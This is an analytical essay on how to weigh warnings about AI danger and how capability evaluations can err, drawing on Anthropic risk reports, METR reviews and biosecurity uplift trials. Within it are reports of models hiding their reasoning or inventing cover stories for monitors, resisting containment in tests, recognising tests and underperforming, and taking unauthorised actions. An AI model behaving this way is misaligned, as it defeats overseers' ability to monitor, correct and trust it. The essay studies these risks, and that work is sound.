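Even a precise warning of extinction is hard to judge by its results, because nobody would be left to judge it if extinction happened, and years of survival are only weak evidence against it. Someone who starts out thinking Hubinger's 10 percent estimate and no risk at all are equally likely to be right should still give Hubinger's estimate a 47 percent chance of being right after ten uneventful years.

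Forecasts of earlier and smaller events would build a record much faster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, predicted in 2023 that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so critics may have to wait until 2043 to show that he was wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that "powerful AI" is one or two years away, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. His estimate can be checked sooner, provided people can agree on what counts as powerful.

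### Does fear sell?

Coxon wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, because people will assume that a technology able to end civilisation can also handle their emails. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who warn of extinction are claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise thinks such predictions attract the press and impress investors.

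Anthropic had warned of existential risks from AI, but investors still bought its shares. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that its initial public offering on November 19 raised more than $81 billion, the most ever raised in one. This is consistent with the critics' account, but also with investors ignoring the warnings and buying the shares for the company's revenue.

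A motive to warn makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company's models are dangerous, and that the company would warn 90 percent of the time if they were. If it would also warn 60 percent of the time when they were safe, because fear helps it sell its products, a warning should raise the listener's estimate only to 14 percent. If it would warn just 5 percent of the time when they were safe, a warning should raise the estimate to 67 percent.

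Warnings from people who lose by giving them are therefore more credible. Coxon gave up a job, though the post also attracted a lot of attention. Companies have a more familiar reason to publicize the dangers of someone else's product. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned to frighten the public about a rival's alternating current. A company may still gain by warning about its own product if this leads to regulation that its smaller competitors can't afford, another suspicion Jones raises.

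### The fear of looking foolish

Companies may gain from warning, but individual experts have reasons to keep quiet. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 percent chance that a dangerous new virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, without which the virus would kill millions. Even if it killed only two million, the vaccine would cost about $100,000 per expected life saved.

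On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' willingness to warn averaged 5.25 if they could do it anonymously and 4.56 if they had to give their names. Their concern about blame averaged 2.90 if they were anonymous and 4.12 if they were named.

Other studies compared an unlikely but severe danger with a likely but milder one. In the storm study, the choice was between a 1 percent chance of 100 million deaths and a 99 percent chance of one million, so the expected number of deaths was almost the same for both.

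| Participants | What they rated | Unlikely, severe danger | Likely, milder danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 Americans, on a storm | Willingness to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| The same people | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| 500 AI researchers, on risks from AI | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

A further 498 elected local officials in the United States also had a stronger preference for anonymity, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale, when a loss of revenue was unlikely but large. In a Chinese version of the storm study, the 381 participants were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity.

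These differences are modest and concern what people say they would do in imagined situations. Even when they had to give their names, people in the virus study were on average slightly more inclined to warn than not. The comparisons in the table vary the severity of the danger as well as its likelihood, so some of the fear may come from having to announce something dramatic. But the fear seems well founded, because Caviola and colleagues found that people, including judges and lawyers, thought a warning less justified when the danger failed to appear.

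Fear of blame can lead to too few warnings even if every expert estimates the danger correctly. Suppose an expert loses 1 unit of reputation when a warning proves false and gains 4 when it proves true. An expert who cared only about reputation would stay silent unless the chance of danger was above 20 percent. If society would benefit from a warning at 1 percent, it would get no warning of dangers with a probability between 1 and 20 percent.

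Fear of crying wolf can also distort the public's picture of expert opinion. When experts disagree about a danger, those with the highest estimates are the most likely to speak, so the public hears claims more alarming than most experts believe.

People were more willing to warn when others had already done so, and more forgiving of a false alarm if the warner had described the danger as unlikely but worth addressing. The first finding may help explain why more than a thousand AI company employees signed a joint statement in 2026. It also suggests that fear of blame now stops fewer people in AI from giving warnings than before.

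### Has the public stopped listening?

Jones writes that people are growing suspicious of the industry's inflated claims but cites no survey to show it. The essay's only survey figure is that 89 percent of the public support regulating AI. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation, which would be unlikely if the audience had stopped paying attention.

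None of this shows whether repeated warnings have changed how much people trust the next one. Someone can support regulation because of copyright or privacy, and can follow a story closely without believing it. A convincing study would survey the same people about successive warnings over several years, and would separate those who lost trust from those who never had any. It would also need to cover which warnings they think failed, since in tornado surveys people's beliefs about false alarms had little to do with the actual record.

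### The warnings of November 2026

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale. Its signatories, who soon numbered more than 1,000, accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors. They include Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. People with such different views can't be endorsing a common estimate of the danger, so the number of signatures is evidence of distrust in Anthropic, not of how dangerous AI is.

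Transformer finds a similar mismatch in Amodei's proposals, which start with transparency laws and would add stronger rules later, even though he thinks there is very little time. Behaviour like this is a fair reason to ask what a company really believes. But a company might sincerely think AI is dangerous and build it anyway because it expects that less careful rivals will build it if it doesn't. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it doesn't act on it, as when a smoker says that cigarettes cause cancer.

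A different warning came from inside the companies on November 24. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

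Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases. Farrell notes that President Trump has called the threats to humanity a "hoax".

Mills gives no probability or date for a disaster. But much of what the sources describe has already happened, so anyone with access to the models and test records could check it now. Their warnings would also be an odd way to market a product, since some of them want the company never to release it, though shareholders may still like to hear how powerful the product is.

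Anonymity probably helped the sources speak, which would be consistent with the experiments, but it makes their warning harder to evaluate. Readers can't tell how many of them had worked on the models or whether they had reached their conclusions independently. Participants in the virus study were assured that decision-makers would take an anonymous warning seriously, but these employees had no such assurance. Caviola and colleagues recommend formal systems for anonymous warnings. Such a system could keep experts' names secret while publishing their qualifications, evidence and risk estimates.

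## Which way do capability evaluations err?

Capability evaluations err in both directions. Written tests probably exaggerate how much a model would help a beginner in a laboratory, while trials with volunteers may understate how much it would help a patient attacker. Nobody has measured how often either kind of test is wrong, because there is no set of models confirmed to be dangerous to try them on.

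### From a threat to a verdict

One evaluation in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows where errors can enter. It addresses the threat that individuals or small groups with few resources might use a model to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. Testing this directly would be irresponsible, so Anthropic used a proxy task, a safer activity that stands in for the real one. Volunteers had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

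The internet-only group scored 25 percent. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much, though every participant made critical mistakes. Anthropic's cutoff for its stronger ASL-3 safeguards was 2.8 times.

| Step | Anthropic's choice | How it could cause a miss | How it could cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | People with few resources | Real attackers may be more skilled than the volunteers | Real attackers may be less skilled |
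| Proxy task | Two days of planning | An attacker could take months | Writing a plan is easier than making a weapon |
| Score | Experts' grades | Volunteers may use the model badly | Graders may give credit for steps that would fail |
| Verdict | A cutoff of 2.8 times | The cutoff may be too high | The cutoff may be too low |

Chance is another source of error. Anthropic gives a margin of plus or minus 13 points on the 63 percent, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 3 times the control group's score, a range that includes the cutoff. The company gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards anyway, because it was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for them. It did rule out that need for Claude Sonnet 4, which raised scores to only 1.70 times the control group's.

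Anthropic never ran this trial on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February. The company saves the trial for weaker models that might not need the safeguards, and uses cheaper automated tests to decide whether a new model is at least as capable as Opus 4. It also admits that it can't easily tell from any of these results how much a model would help a real attacker over several months. It doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, and experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing laboratory work.

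### Why tests miss real abilities

Weak elicitation is probably the most common cause of misses. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On two of the tests, models working alone scored 49 and 61 percent, while novices using models scored 25 and 42 percent. Judging the models by these novices' results would have underrated what a better user could do with them. Refusals can have the same effect. In one of the tests, a refusal scored zero, so a model that was merely unwilling to answer would have looked incapable.

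Outside testers often have too little access and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers can usually question a model and read its answers but can't examine its internal workings. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time would also prevent some false alarms, since testers could repeat a surprising result before reporting it.

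Careful trials take far longer than a week. METR (2026) describes one that its staff helped run. A team of four worked for more than a year before the trial, which lasted eight weeks. Four new frontier models came out during those eight weeks. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

A company could also correctly find that a model lacks an ability at release, and the model could gain that ability later without itself being changed. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. METR thinks outsiders may need months to build the tools that make a new model more useful.

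A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or it may perform below its real ability. Anthropic expected that Opus 4.6 could identify test scenarios at a "low but nontrivial rate". Repeating a test tends to average out bad luck, but it doesn't fix this problem, because the model may underperform every time.

### Why tests raise false alarms

Proxy tasks are usually easier than the activity they stand for. A written question normally supplies the relevant facts and has a known answer. In a laboratory, people have to notice that something has gone wrong before they can ask about it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* makes a similar point about tests that use charts and images from scientific papers, since everyday work involves failed experiments and hard-to-read images.

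Leaked answers can raise scores too. Zhang and colleagues report that a few participants found questions from two of the tests posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one, Humanity's Last Exam, and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other. Humanity's Last Exam was also the test on which novices with models most clearly beat models working alone, by 28 percent to 21 percent for the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions, but some participants may have found the answers. A leak can also raise a model's own score if its training data included the questions.

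Testers may also mistake written knowledge for practical skill. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, reports that the leading model scored 43.8 percent, about twice the average for virologists answering questions in their own specialities. That score makes the model look dangerous, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could carry out the model's advice.

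### What people achieve with a model

The trial that METR's staff helped to run tested this in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants used harmless materials to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6 percent) and four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed them.

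| Trial and task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Anthropic: score for a written plan | 25% | 63% |
| Zhang and colleagues: Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues: all tests combined | About 5% | Just over 17% |

AI helped much more with written and computer work than with laboratory work. (Zhang and colleagues call the novices with AI 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure compares odds. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high.) The comparison between written and laboratory work is rough because the trials used different people and tasks, but a high score on a written test is still weak evidence that a novice could do the same work in a laboratory.

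The laboratory trial is also weak evidence that AI doesn't help. So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. With the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate, someone who began by thinking that AI was equally likely to double the odds or make no difference should lower their confidence in the doubling only from 50 to about 40 percent after a result that isn't statistically significant. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

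It is also unclear whether a lack of practical skill was what held people back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's notebooks and conversations for a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis implied that 56 people had chosen the right pieces and that only 12 of them, or 21 percent, had succeeded at the practical part. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces and used them. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the practical part may have been as high as 41 percent. Those 29 may have been unusually able, but bad advice from the models clearly contributed to the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

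*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, discounting high scores because novices lack practical skill turns some true alarms into misses. But the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, so the trial may also have made the work too easy. METR says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

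Two trials by AI developers show how the choice of measure affects the verdict. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with or without a model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model sometimes gave expert-level instructions across these fields, but the researchers confirmed that it materially improved people's plans only for radiological weapons. A developer who raised an alarm whenever instructions were expert-level would have raised it for other weapons too. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat the quality of instructions as a preliminary signal.

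The developer Reflection made the opposite error. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether novices could better plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with its model, Beam, than with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The results were not statistically significant and included a large outlier. Reflection nevertheless concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift", although a small, noisy trial can't rule out such an effect.

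### When every model passes

A test becomes saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer separate them. Suppose that on a new test, safe models average 40 points and dangerous ones 70, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group. Then d′ is 30/15, or 2. A few years later, safe models average 95 and dangerous ones 97. Luck and faulty questions still cause a standard deviation of 4, so d′ has fallen to 2/4, or 0.5. As the averages converge, d′ approaches zero, and a score barely changes the odds that a model is dangerous.

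Saturation can lead to errors in either direction. If a developer keeps the old cutoff, every new model sets off the alarm, including the safe ones. If the developer decides the test is now meaningless and waits for stronger proof, dangerous models get through.

A model that can't answer basic virology questions probably can't guide someone through making a virus, so a low score was once good evidence of safety, even though a high score was poor evidence of danger. METR writes that by 2025 many tests could no longer give "a clear 'no'".

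A cutoff can also stop separating models before the test does. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic reports 48 percent for Opus 4.6 and 40 percent for an older model with weaker safeguards. Both scores are far enough below the maximum that the test can still distinguish the two models, but both are above the human experts' score, so a cutoff at expert level no longer does. Anthropic could choose a higher cutoff, but it has no dangerous model to calibrate it against.

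The tests of AI research ability have had both problems. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one of Anthropic's internal sets. On another, a score below 0.6 would have led the company to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher, and it scored 0.613. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of this kind had saturated by then.

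### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out the ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. It reported that none of them thought the model could, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

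METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. If the break-even probability were 1 percent, for example, even 16 "Unlikely" answers couldn't show whether the chance was below it.

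The survey also favoured reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff in the introduction that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". When five people initially gave answers that implied more risk, Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant, but it did not follow up with people whose answers implied less. Correcting mistakes in only one direction can bias a survey even if every correction is right. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on the five, and rated this a minor problem.

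In its May summary of the original review, METR added that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR left this criticism out of an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing from it.

METR also thought Anthropic's question was too narrow. AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

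From the report alone, METR would "likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated an important field of research. But Anthropic did not have the evidence from those months of public use when it decided to release the model. Such evidence would come too late for a danger that appears quickly and can't be undone.

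### The missing answer key

No one has measured the hit rate or false-alarm rate of capability evaluations against real danger. The US Air Force could measure how often its technicians missed cracks because someone knew which metal specimens were cracked. Measuring these rates for AI evaluations would require some models known to be capable of helping a novice make a weapon and others known to be incapable of it.

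No model has been confirmed as dangerous, because nobody is known to have caused mass casualties with a biological weapon built with a model's help, and researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to try. Developers treat some models as dangerous, but mostly because of their test scores, so using those models to check the same tests would be circular. Confirming that a model is safe is almost as hard, because an absence of attacks proves little.

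The statistical power of the laboratory trial is the closest available substitute for a hit rate. If AI doubled the odds of success at the trial's tasks, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting it, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. That corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3. If AI tripled the odds, the chance of detection would be 73 percent and d′ about 2.3. These figures don't include errors from using harmless laboratory tasks as a proxy for making a weapon.

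Researchers could check cheaper tests against large trials, though the trials can also be wrong. In mid-2025, for example, written tests suggested that leading models were better than most virologists, but the laboratory trial then found no significant benefit to novices. The written tests may have raised a false alarm, or the trial may have missed a real danger, and one disagreement isn't enough to tell which.

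METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the tests that companies use for each release. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of written biology tests. Adding another model to a trial is fairly easy once the volunteers have been recruited. But two trials a year would produce only 20 in a decade, and the models tested in the first few would be long out of date by the end.

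## How have AI companies acted when danger was uncertain?

AI companies have had to decide whether to treat their models as dangerous without knowing how often their tests are wrong. In 2025 three leading developers each raised an alarm about biological weapons on evidence they considered inconclusive. All three still released their models, with extra precautions, so a false alarm would have done limited harm. In 2026 Anthropic was more hesitant to declare that AI had doubled the pace of AI progress, an alarm that could lead to calls for a halt.

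### Three alarms about biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, as its first model with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. The company's policy at the time, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), publicly committed it not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In the planning trial described earlier, Opus 4 had scored below the cutoff for ASL-3 safeguards, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the danger. The company called its decision to apply the safeguards precautionary and provisional, and said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold.

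The safeguards had two parts. Filters blocked requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security measures made the model harder to steal, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Anthropic had tested a prototype of the filters on an older model earlier that year. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the use of computing power by about 24 percent. Those figures are only a rough guide for Opus 4, but they suggest that the filters caused most users little inconvenience.

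OpenAI took a similar step on July 17 with ChatGPT Agent, which could browse websites and complete tasks for its users. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* explains that OpenAI checks whether its models reach "High" or "Critical" capability in dangerous fields. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but treated it as High, largely because of its results on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. One program then flagged conversations about biology, and a second, more capable one decided whether to block the answer. These safeguards mainly burdened biologists with legitimate questions. In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

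Google DeepMind sets an alert below each of its main thresholds, so that it should go off before a model becomes dangerous. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks by solving enough difficult hacking exercises. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released on August 1, set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios. Google responds to an alert by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. This mostly takes staff time, and little enough of it to justify an alert that is often false.

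Nobody knows whether these alarms were true. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used the leading models of the same period, makes it somewhat more likely that they were false, but it was too small to be conclusive. Someone who in May 2025 put the chance that AI doubled novices' odds of success at 30 percent should have lowered it to about 22 percent after seeing the result. If their break-even probability was 10 percent, they should still have wanted the safeguards.

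The three companies' decisions amount to less than three separate pieces of evidence that the danger was real, because all three companies relied heavily on written tests, which probably exaggerate how much a model would help in a laboratory.

The alarms may also have been early rather than wrong. Forecasting AI Futures dates AI's ability to help novices acquire and use biological weapons to late 2025, and by September 2026 Anthropic thought Mythos 5.1 might have that ability. If a later model was going to cross the threshold within a year or so, a premature alarm only made Anthropic start paying for filters sooner. Starting sooner gave the company time to find faults in the filters before they mattered, and it took eleven months to notice a large one.

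### Caution in the August 2026 risk report

In a risk report published on August 14, 2026, covering its models up to July 15, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Misalignment roughly means that a model pursues ends its developers would reject. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. It chose the higher one because incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it less certain.

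Acting more cautiously under uncertainty is sensible, but here Anthropic put the caution into the rating itself, so a reader can't tell how much of "low" is the company's estimate and how much is a safety margin. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks "very low" is misleading and leans towards "medium", but adds that he doesn't think the words have strict definitions. Anthropic could have avoided much of this confusion by giving a probability.

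Anthropic's handling of the unreleased Model 2 was easier to follow. The model was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a public release. Staff briefly reviewed it before anyone used it widely inside the company, and Mowshowitz reports that they first deployed it where controls were better. This is a modest response to a weak alarm, since it delays some internal work and leaves the larger decisions open.

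### Had AI doubled the pace of AI progress?

The report's most disputed judgment concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out Anthropic's definition. The company reaches its threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. It must compare the current pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained progress it has made without such help. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. (A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also count, but the company doesn't think it is close to having one.)

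The company's public position changed within three months.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Risk report, public version | Faster "by less than a factor of 2" |
| August 14 | Risk report, private version | Probably just below 2, plausibly above |
| November 2 | First amendment to the share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review | Private figures imply 1.97, and Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15 |
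| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by the models it expects |

The last two judgments are compatible. One is about a single model, and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Zinner reports that METR thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

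### The difference between 1.97 and 2

Over a year, the difference between 1.97 times the old pace and exactly twice the old pace is 11 days of progress at the old pace. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. Mowshowitz gives METR's estimate for October as roughly 2 times, with a range from about 1.3 to 3.

Suppose that is a 95 percent range and that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low by any given factor. Then an estimate of 1.97 leaves about a 47 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic would have needed an estimate below about 1.4 to be 95 percent sure that the pace had not doubled, or above about 2.8 to be 95 percent sure that it had. Mowshowitz lists other recent estimates of at least 1.5, about 1.7 and about 1.9, none of which could settle the question with an error this large.

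The company could still have decided what to do. If its break-even probability were 10 percent, it should have acted once the estimate reached about 1.5, because there would then be a 10 percent chance that the true figure was above 2. Waiting for an estimate of 2 means waiting until that chance is about 50 percent, which makes sense only if a false alarm is as bad as a miss. A company that compares its best estimate directly with the threshold is therefore treating the two errors as equally bad, whether or not it means to.

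Reporting only whether an estimate is above or below the threshold also omits most of the information. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two". In August the public heard that the speed-up was less than twofold, and in November Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. The private August estimate was already close to 2, so someone who followed only the news might overestimate how much research sped up in the autumn.

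Part of the disagreement was about what caused the speed-up. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had come from factors other than AI, although it thought AI had been a key factor in keeping the pace high since then. Cotra thinks automation probably accounts for most of the current speed-up. Measuring the pace more exactly would not resolve this, because it wouldn't show how fast the company would have gone without AI.

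### Evidence that arrives late

Progress in AI is hard to measure until it has happened. In its original prospectus of October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that it had previously failed to identify such an acceleration as it happened.

Suppose a company measures its research pace as an average over the previous 12 months, and its research suddenly becomes 2.5 times as fast. Four months later, the measured pace is only 1.5 times the old one. It reaches twice the old pace after eight months, and in that time the company has made as much progress as it used to make in 20 months. If the measure were noisy, people would take even longer to be convinced.

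People outside the company see the change even later. Mowshowitz notes that adding unreleased internal models to the data raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider with access only to public models could analyse the data correctly and still get a reassuring but outdated answer.

An earlier sign might be how much AI speeds up researchers' work. Cotra argues that this work must speed up by much more than twofold before overall progress doubles. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power each contributed half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If those matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times (3 × 3) as much research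 work.

Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten as researchers use up the easier ideas. She calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

Such reports can come months before a change in the trend, but they are less reliable. In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) recommended more leading indicators but warned, based on its own research, that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's. A company that relies on early signs should therefore expect more false alarms than one that waits for the trend to change.

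### Sounding the alarm on a forecast

Anthropic's definition includes progress the company expects, so it can sound the alarm without waiting for the trend to appear. It did so on November 10, basing its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

This solves the problem of late evidence, but outsiders can no longer check the alarm. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. If those models turn out to be ordinary, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the forecast was careless or reasonable but unlucky.

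Anthropic also had an unusual legal reason to disclose the risk. It made the declaration in a document for investors nine days before its shares went on sale. A company that leaves a known risk out of such a document may face lawsuits. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The legal risk may have pushed Anthropic towards disclosure more strongly than its safety policy did, though that doesn't make the forecast wrong.

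Anthropic already meant the threshold to be early, so declaring it met on a forecast makes the warning earlier still. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the August report, Anthropic calls a doubling "a potential early warning". The danger is a runaway process in which AI improves AI and produces a year of progress equivalent to multiplying computing power by between a thousand and ten billion.

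Whether that is excessive depends on how the company responds. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of important AI development work, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and an internal team that is better than outside bounty hunters at finding holes in its safeguards. It would want most of these even if the forecast proved wrong, so a false alarm does little harm. But these measures may also avert little of the danger, and Mowshowitz thinks they would not be enough even if the company completed all of them. In November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

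### The six-week delay

Anthropic chose a more expensive response on November 30. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed the public release of its newest model and limited its own employees' use of it. In an essay that day, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that without matching safeguards the model was more likely to help malicious users or take unauthorised actions, such as hacking. The filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard" that Anthropic wanted for more capable models.

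The delay is to last six weeks, but Amodei said it could go on longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company will also try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to train later ones.

Amodei called such delays costly but gave no figure. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $180 million a day, or roughly $7.6 billion over six weeks. Existing models stay on sale, so the company loses only the revenue the new model would have added. If that were 5 percent of the total, the delay would cost about $380 million. Anthropic plans to use the time to improve its filters and monitoring, which makes the delay easier to justify.

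The weak point is that Anthropic will decide for itself whether it is satisfied enough to end the delay, and Johnson's account gives no test result that would require an extension. By January the company will have lost six weeks of sales from the new model, and rivals may have released theirs. A standard published beforehand would be harder to relax under that pressure.

Amodei also made clear that Anthropic would not hold back alone while competitors overtook it. He hopes the delay will encourage other companies to support a broader slowdown, and he favours legislation that would let a federal body decide when companies must pause training. If rivals follow, the delay could avert far more harm than six weeks of caution at one company would, but otherwise customers may use a competitor's model with weaker safeguards.

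### Do companies rewrite thresholds when models approach them?

A company can avoid an alarm by redefining what triggers it. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026). The table lists some of the changes to specific tests, thresholds and security requirements. It omits other changes, including the complete rewrite of February 2026 and new rules on outside review.

| Date | Change | Effect |
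|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test models every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| March 2025 | Add a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| May 14, 2025 | Stop requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| April 2, 2026 | Specify that "doubling" refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity | Looser than one reading of the old wording |
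| May 26, 2026 | Redefine the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Looser |

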